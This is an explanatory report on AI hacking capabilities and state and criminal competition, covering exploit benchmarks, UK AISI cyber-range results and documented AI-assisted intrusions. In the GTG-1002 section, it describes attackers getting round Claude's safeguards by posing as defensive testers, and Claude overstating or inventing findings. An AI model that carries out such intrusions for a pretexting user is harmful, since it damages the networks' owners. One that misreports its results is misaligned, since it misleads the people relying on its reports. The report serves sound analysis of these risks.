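# AI Hacking and the Competition Between States and Criminal Groups

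## What are AI cyber capabilities, and who is competing over them?

AI cyber capabilities are the abilities of artificial intelligence systems to find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, and break into computer networks and work inside them. The term also covers the defensive work of repairing flaws and catching intruders. Until a few years ago, nearly all of this required skilled people, who were scarce and expensive. AI models now do a good deal of it, and intelligence agencies, militaries, criminals and defenders all have reasons to want the best models.

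### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system's owner did not intend. An exploit is working code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. When the software's maker learns of the flaw, it can issue a patch, a fix that protects only machines whose owners install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists.

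A software flaw stays useful to attackers long after its patch comes out, though zero-days get most of the attention. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, calls a vulnerability "known" if it has a patch. Attackers who rely on known vulnerabilities need only find systems that nobody has updated. Even state-backed hackers often work this way, according to the NCSC annual review described in Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

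An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out a series of steps towards a goal instead of only answering questions. It runs a command, reads the result and picks the next command. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* gives Claude Mythos Preview as an example. Anthropic, the American company that built it, says it can find zero-days and turn them into working exploits by itself. Because of this ability, Anthropic restricts access to the Mythos line. It sells the public a related model, Claude Fable, with stronger safeguards, which are training, filters and account checks meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Both are frontier models, meaning they are among the most capable of their time.

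An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run without the maker being able to monitor or control its use. Anthropic can close the account of a customer who misuses Claude, but the maker of an open-weight model can't cut off someone who has already downloaded it.

### An intrusion, stage by stage

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer network, whether to spy, steal, extort or sabotage. Security specialists often divide it into seven stages, using a scheme from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin.

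Suppose a group wants the design files of an engineering firm. In *reconnaissance*, it chooses the firm, learns who works there and finds which of its systems face the internet. In *weaponisation*, it prepares an exploit and the malicious program that goes with it. *Delivery* gets the program to the firm, perhaps in an email to someone in accounts. In *exploitation*, the code runs and gets in through a flaw. *Installation* leaves a hidden way back in, and *command and control* is the channel through which the intruders send instructions. Finally, in *actions on objectives*, the group finds the design files on the network and copies them out. A gang after a ransom would encrypt the files instead, and a saboteur would wipe them.

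*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) estimates how skilled labour was divided among the stages of a cyberattack before AI. It draws on thirteen damaging attacks since 2010. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what a Google specialist of middling skill would need to repeat each stage without AI tools. On average, they put weaponisation at about 36 per cent of the resources, reconnaissance at about 19 per cent and installation at 3 per cent. Actions on objectives came to nearly 18 per cent, but the figure falls to 11 per cent without the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. These are guesses by ten people at one company about operations they did not run, so the ranking deserves more trust than the percentages.

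The rarest skill was finding a flaw that nobody else knew about. Rodriguez and colleagues note that the search for a zero-day can take months of expert work. Writing the exploit seems to have been quicker. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied more than 200 zero-days and their exploits. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) reports that they found a median of 22 days from a usable flaw to a fully working exploit. Frontier models can reportedly cut the whole job, including the search, from months to hours, according to CSA Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026).

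AI also saves attackers work outside exploit development. In May 2025 the NCSC judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI for reconnaissance, vulnerability research, exploit development, tricking people into granting access, simple malware and processing stolen data. Help with processing is useful because a spy agency that copies a ministry's entire archive still needs someone to read it, and people with the right language and clearance are also scarce.

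The same AI model can help different attackers in different ways. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) broke this down by stage of attack and type of attacker, and Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish two effects. "Capability uplift" lets people mount attacks that were beyond them, while "throughput uplift" lets people who could already mount attacks do so faster and more often. A gang of beginners gains mainly from capability uplift, and an established spy agency gains mainly from throughput uplift.

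### Why one skill serves everybody

Looking for a vulnerability means looking for an input that makes a program do something it should not. The technology for doing this is dual-use, because defenders and attackers search for the same flaws and differ only in what they do after finding one. A developer writes a patch, while a spy uses the flaw to read email, a saboteur to stop a pump, and a thief to lock files and demand payment.

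Two cases from 2026 show how AI can help both defenders and attackers. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that the preview version of Mythos helped identify 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Nobody disclosed how severe they were. Earlier testing with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus, had found 22, of which 14 were high-severity. In a Google Cloud report, Google's threat researchers described the first zero-day exploit that they believe was developed with AI. A criminal planned to use it against many victims at once, but Google thinks its own discovery of the flaw may have prevented that.

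Disclosing a flaw so that defenders can fix it also shows attackers where to look. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) notes that attacks on a vulnerability can rise by several orders of magnitude after disclosure, although it found no matching rise in exploitation when firms with access to Mythos began to find more flaws. According to the NCSC, attackers were already exploiting flaws within days of disclosure in 2025. An owner who takes a month to install patches is therefore worse off during that month than if nobody had found the flaw.

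Dual use also makes safeguards hard to design. A request to find a bug in a piece of code looks the same whether it comes from the code's maintainer or from someone who plans to steal from its users. A filter that refused all such requests would block defenders too, so companies now check who the customer is as well as what the customer asks.

### What each competitor wants

Intelligence services want lasting secret access, and their best operations never become news. A good zero-day suits them because it can remain useful for years. In the RAND data, an average of 6.9 years passed between a zero-day's private discovery and its public disclosure.

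Militaries want the option to disrupt, so they may hold access to a power grid or a port for years without using it. When they or intelligence agencies do act, the results can be physical. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, used four zero-days in Microsoft software to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme.

Criminal groups want money and mostly do not care who it comes from, so old, unpatched flaws in thousands of ordinary companies are at least as attractive to them as one brilliant exploit. In its review of 2024, the NCSC ranked ransomware, malicious software that locks data until the victim pays, as the most pervasive cyber threat to British organisations. North Korea does not fit neatly into any of these groups, because its state hackers both collect intelligence and raise money to get round sanctions.

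Defenders, including software makers, hospital IT departments and government agencies, want flaws fixed. Some of these agencies have conflicting interests, because their state spies on other networks as well as protecting its own. As Ablon explained in 2017, disclosing a flaw protects a state's own side if rivals already know about it, but if they don't, disclosure protects the rivals and closes a way in for the state's own spies. RAND found that the chance of a second party discovering the same flaw was only about 5.7 per cent a year, and concluded that keeping quiet could be a reasonable policy. That figure comes from a time when people did the searching. If several governments and a few gangs all run comparable models over the same code, they will presumably find the same flaws much more often, which weakens the case for keeping quiet.

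States tolerate espionage from one another up to a point. Nearly all of them practise it, no general treaty forbids it in peacetime, and they usually respond to spying with a protest, an expulsion or a criminal charge. They are less tolerant of destructive attacks, which do damage that a government must explain to its own public and can put lives at risk. *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026) reports that at the start of November 2026 hackers tampered with refrigeration systems at dozens of European grocery stores and spoiled the food. French blood banks were also affected. Some experts suspect Russia and others suspect Iran, and no clear evidence links the attack to AI.

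Espionage and sabotage can share every stage of an intrusion except the last. An electricity company that finds a foreign intruder on its network cannot easily tell whether the intruder came to read documents or to prepare to cut off power, and its government has to decide how to respond without knowing. AI agents that shorten the time between entry and action give the company and its government less time to determine the intruder's purpose.

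### Is it an arms race?

In one sense, yes: each side's spending changes what the other side's spending is worth. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a formal model of attackers and defenders who both invest in AI, expresses this as a ratio. Let *q* stand for how insecure a system is, *a* for the attacker's investment in AI and *d* for the defender's. Then

R = (∂q/∂a) / (−∂q/∂d)

The numerator of R is how much one more unit of attacking AI raises insecurity, and the denominator is how much one more unit of defensive AI lowers it. When R is below 1, the defender gets more for each unit spent. In the model, attacking AI both strengthens attacks and wears down the defender's AI. The second effect is zero when the defender has no AI and grows as the defender buys more. R therefore rises with defensive spending, and a defender who starts with the advantage can see it shrink. This result comes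 from the model's equations and is not a measurement, but it captures the treadmill people have in mind when they talk about an arms race.

Otherwise, the comparison to an arms race is poor. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, rejects it for military AI in general. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) summarises his argument that AI is a diffuse general-purpose technology rather than a countable weapon, and that military spending on it is growing far more slowly than spending does in a true arms race. Scharre sees something closer to an ordinary security dilemma, in which each state alarms the others by taking steps to protect itself. Hacking tools fit the arms-race comparison even less well than drones do.

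AI cyber capabilities are easy to copy. A country can lose its lead in them when others download an open-weight model, which cannot happen with bombers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, in discussing biological and chemical weapons, that users can remove many safeguards from open-weight models. Safeguards against hacking are no harder to remove than those against biological and chemical weapons.

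Private companies also build the leading systems. Governments have helped. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year contest, which ended in August 2025, for programs that find and patch flaws without human help. But the British defence institute RUSI observes that, for many organisations, adopting AI for defence will largely mean using the products of frontier AI firms. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that access to these models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence, and that somebody else can revoke that access.

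The competitors also work in secret. Their hacking capabilities are harder to count than missile silos, which satellites can see. Almost 40 per cent of the zero-days in RAND's collection were still unknown to the public when the study came out. A government cannot reveal its zero-days to frighten a rival, because the software's maker would patch them. Outsiders know about AI hacking largely from operations that somebody caught and chose to publicise, so careless hackers are probably over-represented.

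The analogy also fails for patches, because a fix for a widely used browser protects everyone who installs it, including government agencies in Washington and Beijing.

### Turning points, November 2025 to December 2026

- **November 2025:** Anthropic discloses a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign in which its Claude Code tool did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, as SOCRadar's *AI Across the Attack Chain From Recon to Execution* (2026) recounts.
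- **Spring 2026:** Anthropic launches Project Glasswing to help technology companies and security agencies prepare for models like Mythos Preview, as NCSC New Zealand describes.
- **15 April 2026:** CSA Singapore advises organisations to prepare for attackers who use frontier models.
- **22 June 2026:** The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warn that assumptions about risk can go out of date in months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).
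- **July 2026:** Britain previews Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents, as Martin notes.
- **October 2026:** A China-linked group uses an AI-powered tool against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries in 11 days, as Sabin reports.
- **3 November 2026:** The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warns of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents, in remarks that Martin previewed.
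- **December 2026:** The NCSC publishes *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

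## How much of a cyberattack can AI carry out?

In tests, AI can carry out nearly all of a cyberattack as long as nobody is guarding the network. By December 2026, the best models could work through a well-secured simulated company network from start to finish without human help, typically for a few hundred dollars or less. It is much less clear how they would fare against a security team that fights back.

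Headlines tend to combine three abilities that testers measure separately: finding a vulnerability, turning it into an exploit, and running a whole intrusion. Testers separate them because a model can be good at one and poor at the others. For example, it may find a flaw but be unable to exploit it. Much of an intrusion doesn't require a new flaw. An attacker can get in with a stolen password or a careless setting, then take dozens of tedious steps to move from one machine to the next.

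### Finding a vulnerability

The simplest test is whether a model can trigger a known software vulnerability. CyberGym tests this with a set of tasks built from real software. When Anthropic ran it in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent and the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 66.6 per cent, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Because the flaws are known, the answers may be in the model's training data. Anthropic described its efforts to limit that effect, but it is hard to rule out.

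Anthropic also had Mythos Preview look for zero-days and build exploits for them (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, 2026). This avoids the training-data problem, because no model can have memorised a flaw that nobody had found. Mythos helped identify 271 flaws in Firefox, which is probably impressive, but nobody knows how many there were to find, so the count can't be turned into a score.

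Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses a third method, capture-the-flag tasks. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

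### From flaw to exploit

An attacker who can crash a program is still far from controlling it. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic write that the company worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to go from a crash to control by building the parts of an exploit and joining them into a complete attack. In April, public tests were too easy to measure this ability. In May, Anthropic reported results on two new academic benchmarks and an updated benchmark of its own.

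Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built ExploitBench to test how far AI models can get in exploiting software vulnerabilities. It uses 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and Edge. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, which is roughly what an attacker has the day after an update comes out. A program then checks for 16 abilities, from the first signs of a working attack to running any code the attacker chooses.

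Every model in the test could trigger the bugs. Nearly all then got stuck at the V8 sandbox, a barrier meant to stop an attacker who exploits a flaw in the engine from getting deeper into the browser. Mythos Preview reached the top level, running arbitrary code, on 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities. No other model did so on the standard setup, though one did it twice with its own proprietary tooling. In one case, Mythos carried out a plan that Lee had privately discussed with the person who wrote an earlier exploit for the same bug. They had dropped the plan as too complicated.

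ExploitGym, a broader test from the University of California, Berkeley and three other institutions, has 898 patched vulnerabilities, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. With two hours per task and security protections switched off, Mythos Preview broke in through the intended flaw 157 times, against 15 for Opus 4.6. Counting break-ins through other flaws raises the totals to 226 for Mythos Preview, about a quarter of the tasks, and 36 for Opus 4.6.

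Anthropic's own benchmark, SCONE-bench, measures hacking skill in dollars. Models attack copies of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, and are scored on how much money they could have stolen. Mythos Preview took a simulated $35 million from 12 contracts, $15 million more than the next-best model. Cheng and colleagues report that the amount taken by Anthropic's newest models has been doubling every 0.7 months. That rate is weak evidence of a trend because, with only 12 contracts, one valuable target can change the total by millions. Mythos Preview led largely because it was the only model to exploit all 12.

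Anthropic sells the model and ran these trials itself. For ExploitBench, at least, Lee and Brumley checked the results and transcripts.

### Was Mythos exceptional?

Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and reports one of their better arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. The blogger Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, adds that the capture-the-flag scores roughly follow the existing trend, and that several companies had been approaching this level for a year.

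Both points seem right, but they show only that Anthropic had no monopoly on the ability, not that the ability is small. If two companies reach the same level within weeks of each other, restricting one company's model gains less time than it seems to. AISI's independent tests support a middle position, with steady improvement on the self-contained puzzles and a much bigger change on whole intrusions.

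### A practice network with 32 steps

AISI tests AI models on whole intrusions using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company. The model begins with access to the network and must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To do this, it has to explore the network, steal passwords, move between machines and take apart unfamiliar software to see how it works.

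*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps in 9 groups. A model earns credit for each milestone it reaches, so a failed run still shows how far it got. The model works as an agent with access to Kali Linux, a standard collection of security-testing tools. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

AISI estimated in its April post that the job would take a human 20 hours, but Bowley gives AISI's estimate as 14 hours. Both figures are estimates, so a comparison such as "two days' expert work" is only rough.

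Before Mythos, the best performer was Claude Opus 4.6, which completed an average of 16 steps. An attempt reportedly cost about £65. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 runs. Its seven failed runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, only about two more than Opus's average. Because the data are at the end of the attack, only the three complete runs reached them.

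A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower involves operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The earlier version had got stuck in the range's ordinary office-network sections. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview.

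### What a successful run costs

The price of an attempt can mislead, because an attacker pays for the failures too. Let *C* be the cost of one attempt and *p* the chance that it succeeds. If attempts are independent, an attacker who keeps trying needs 1/*p* of them on average, so

expected cost per success = *C* / *p*

If an attempt costs £65, a completed attack costs an average of about £217 at a success rate of 3 in 10, £108 at 6 in 10 and £1,300 at 1 in 20. The £65 figure was for Opus, not Mythos, so only the proportions between these costs matter here. Opus 4.6 never completed the attack, so we can't estimate the cost of a success from its results, even by doubling the £65 spent on half the steps.

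Ten runs is also a very small sample. With 3 successes in 10, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 7 to 65 per cent. At £65 an attempt, each success would cost between £100 and nearly £1,000 on average. The improvement from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 could be partly luck.

Still, even the top of that range is cheap. An attacker with a 3 in 10 chance of success per run has a 92 per cent chance that at least one of seven runs works. An agency or gang with any budget can therefore make up for a model that succeeds only sometimes by paying a modest amount for more runs. The improvement from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding matters much more to such attackers than the improvement from sometimes to usually.

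### How fast is this changing?

AISI also tracks progress on its narrower hacking tasks by estimating a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with 80 per cent reliability. A task's length is the time AISI estimates a human expert would take to complete it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow slightly less than threefold at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures the same thing for software engineering, imply a doubling every 4.2 months.

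Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both of AISI's trends, and AISI's tasks are now almost too easy to measure further progress. Only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what AISI allows on its ranges. When AISI removed the limit, success rates were so high that it could not calculate a time horizon. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Both problems make the exact doubling time less reliable, but the pre-Mythos trend did not depend on any single model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

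### Zero Energy

AISI responded by building a harder range, Zero Energy. It spent five months on the work with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The range represents a firm that produces valuable commercial research and follows many of the practices that security advisers recommend. Unlike in The Last Ones, AISI planted no route for the attacker to discover, so a model had to find one that the designers had not intended.

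AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. OpenAI had released all three models between July and November. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

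| Model | Range | Runs that finished the attack | True success rates compatible with this (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
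| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models cost between $10 and $11 an hour, so the newer one is cheaper per run because it finishes sooner. With a success rate near 1, a success costs little more than a run. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate were 74 per cent, the bottom of the interval in the table, a success would cost only about $230.

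AISI reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. The best AI hackers can therefore do more than replay known tricks quickly, a limit that people had commonly cited as reassurance. AISI also said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached "Critical", a danger threshold the company sets for hacking ability.

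So far, these results cover only OpenAI's models. AISI expects to test other developers' models later, but Anthropic's Mythos models do not yet have a Zero Energy score to compare with OpenAI's. In June, Epoch AI judged that Claude Mythos 5 improved only modestly on Mythos Preview in hacking benchmarks, though that assessment may now be out of date.

### What the ranges leave out

The biggest omission from these tests is defenders. On The Last Ones, nobody watches the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI acknowledged this in April and promised ranges with monitoring, software that detects intruders on individual machines, and people or systems that respond in real time. Zero Energy partly fulfils that promise. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* explains that it has stronger security controls but still no defenders to spot an intruder and fight back. By AISI's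 own account, its tests leave open whether a model could stay hidden in a live network, hold on to its access there or cause damage.

This affects the cost calculation above, which assumed that a failed attempt costs only money. On a real network it may also cost the attacker the target. Suppose that each failure has a chance *d* of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. The chance of ever succeeding is then

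*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

With *p* at 0.3 and *d* at 0.5, the attacker's chance of success is 46 per cent, however much the attacker spends. With *d* at zero, as on the ranges, it is 100 per cent. The formula overstates the attacker's chances, because defenders can also interrupt a run that would have succeeded. Detection matters most to a spy who wants to stay in a network for years, while a thief who needs only an afternoon may not care about being noticed the next day.

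The evidence is also weak on whether AI can break into a network in the first place. The Last Ones starts with the attacker already inside. On Zero Energy, a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, though it didn't give them login details. The range is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services.

The tests may also understate what the models can do. Zero Energy has no real users, so a model could not trick an employee into handing over a password, which is how many real intrusions begin. AISI describes its findings as a lower bound on the models' abilities. Its April tests also suggest this, because Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit.

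AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer who gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same tasks would not get the same results. Switching them off is the right choice for measuring ability, but it gives little evidence of how often the safeguards would hold.

Some evidence comes from outside the ranges. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. These cases show that the models' skill carries over to real networks, but not that it carries over to well-defended ones.

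### How official judgements have moved

In May 2025 the NCSC forecast that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely" by 2027 and that skilled people would still need to be involved. In British intelligence assessments, "unlikely" means a roughly 25 to 35 per cent chance. The agency also warned that technical surprise was likely.

Whether that forecast has failed depends on what "advanced" means. If it means an unaided attack on a hardened network, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have done it in a laboratory. If it also means staying hidden from competent defenders, nobody has shown it on AISI's ranges. The forecast now looks wrong on the narrower point that skilled people must stay involved, because the Astra models needed none once a run had begun.

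The Five Eyes statement of 22 June 2026 came after AISI's Mythos results and before Zero Energy. People often shorten it to "months, not years", which blurs two claims. The first, quoted in Computer Weekly, is that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months. That was plainly true by then, because AISI's estimate of the doubling time had changed by almost half in one winter. The second and bolder claim, quoted by Martin, is that AI will fundamentally transform both attack and defence, and that "The timeline is not years, it is months."

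Five months later, the evidence for the bolder claim was mixed. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, judged AI highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups, but unlikely to change their basic goals. The review also warned that AI-powered malware was likely to hit British infrastructure by 2028 (Constantin, *NCSC annual review*, 2026). But at the start of November, experts had seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws.

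Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026) adds in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. So the attacks officials were seeing were well behind what the best models could do on a cyber range.

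The NCSC published its "major step change" post on the same day as the Zero Energy results. According to KBY Technologies, the agency thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of its basic security standards. It cautions that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and expects that defenders could probably detect such attacks, though they would still have to respond in time. It also expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027, and advises organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, which would include its own May 2025 forecast.

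## How have states used AI in real intrusions?

Publicly known state hackers have used ordinary commercial versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek's. These models are much weaker than the ones that solved Zero Energy. In the best-documented cases, AI agents did most of the routine work of an intrusion, while people chose the targets and decided what to steal. The evidence tying these cases to a particular government is usually weaker than the headlines suggest.

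### The campaign Anthropic found in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The company spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the organisations affected.

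The hackers pretended to work for legitimate security firms carrying out defensive tests. Their software then divided the work among several copies of Claude, which searched for exposed systems, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, collected passwords, moved from machine to machine and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Most of the tools were standard open-source software. People picked the targets and stepped in before the agents exploited a flaw, used stolen passwords to go deeper, or copied data out.

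Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the volume of requests and their pace, which reached several per second, far faster than anyone can type. The company does not define a unit of tactical work, but it gives timings for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours taking data from a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes. People therefore accounted for between 1 and 14 per cent of the time in these examples, but that time included the most important decisions and does not count the work of building the system. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is therefore better evidence of how much labour the group saved than of how independently Claude acted.

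The group lost some of that time because of Claude's errors. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The hackers had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Critics complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing they could check. Its 13-page report names no victims and lists no indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, which other defenders could use to look for the same intruder. It also doesn't explain how the company linked the group to the Chinese state. Its closest thing to an explanation is that the group seems to have passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying, which sounds more like a large organisation than a few freelancers.

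The campaign is very probably real, and one reason to think so is that other researchers later caught a Chinese group using Claude Code with a similar cover story. The attribution to Beijing still relies only on Anthropic's claim, and Anthropic has since become slightly more cautious. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the same operation as a "suspected state-sponsored campaign".

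### Four days in Taiwan

On 12 August 2026, the Israeli security company Dream described an intrusion into the systems of an Asian government that it did not name. The *Financial Times* identified the target as Taiwan. Dream had found an online archive of nearly 1,400 files that the attackers' AI agents had produced as they worked.

The operation lasted about four days in early July and came in 12 waves, with up to eight agents working at once on different targets or techniques. Liu reports in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* that the agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 user accounts and extracted 2,500 personnel records. Other reports of Dream's findings give the last two figures as minimums. Blanchard and Satter (2026) report in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* that the personnel records came from the justice ministry.

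The attackers built the system from two publicly available agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw. When a route failed, the agents searched vulnerability databases and published research for alternatives, scored them by their chance of success and tried the best one. Separate agents rechecked each finding before the system accepted it, which dealt with the problem that had slowed GTG-1002. Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, notes that none of the reported breaches needed a zero-day. The agents exploited known kinds of weakness, such as passwords that could be predicted from an employee's identification number.

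Reports differ on how far the intrusion spread. Lagonsin writes that the operation "moved into" a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, but the passage of Dream's post quoted in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* describes the agents scanning those organisations for weaknesses. Scanning an organisation's systems does not mean gaining access to them, and no published account shows that the agents took data from the nuclear agency.

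Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed part of the story the next day. It said that overseas attackers had targeted government agencies in July, combining manual work with AI agents such as OpenClaw, and that the agencies had dealt with the incident. It did not name China or endorse Dream's figures. The ministry says its own monitoring unit detected the attack, but *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* account in which Dream detected it first. Official alerts began on 20 July, after the four days had ended if Dream's dates are right.

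The ministry's word "hybrid" also fits the evidence better than the "fully automated" attack that one Taiwanese expert described to Liu. Dream called the attack "near-autonomous" and wrote that such a system needs careful tuning before it works. Cris Thomas of the code security company Semgrep told Blanchard and Satter that "there was a capable operator in charge" and that somebody still had to choose the target and set the objective.

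It is unknown who that operator worked for. The operator was likely Chinese, because the internal notes were in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and Taiwan is an obvious target for Beijing. But a contractor or a freelancer could have written the same notes, and Dream has not linked the operation to a state or a named group. The firm also declined to share its data with Reuters. The victim confirmed the Taiwan case, so it is better established as an event than the GTG-1002 campaign, but its link to a state is weaker.

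### More attacks from cheaper models

Later in August, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their number of attacks since they began using AI. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, which carries Bloomberg's story, gives no starting figure, dates or definition of an attack.

Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on the island's key infrastructure in 2025, only 6 per cent more than in 2024. That is about 30 every second, so nearly all of them must be automated probes. TeamT5 is presumably counting something closer to a hacking operation, over a different period. Even if TeamT5 is right that attempts doubled, the timing alone cannot show that AI caused the increase, and successful intrusions may not have doubled.

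TeamT5's individual cases are more useful, because they come from scripts and logs the firm obtained. A group it calls Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write exploits. Another, Teleboyi, used DeepSeek to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third, Huapi, used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek, to attack a Taiwanese company's email system. These are ordinary tasks that a junior hacker could do, so a group that can give them to a cheap model needs fewer junior hackers.

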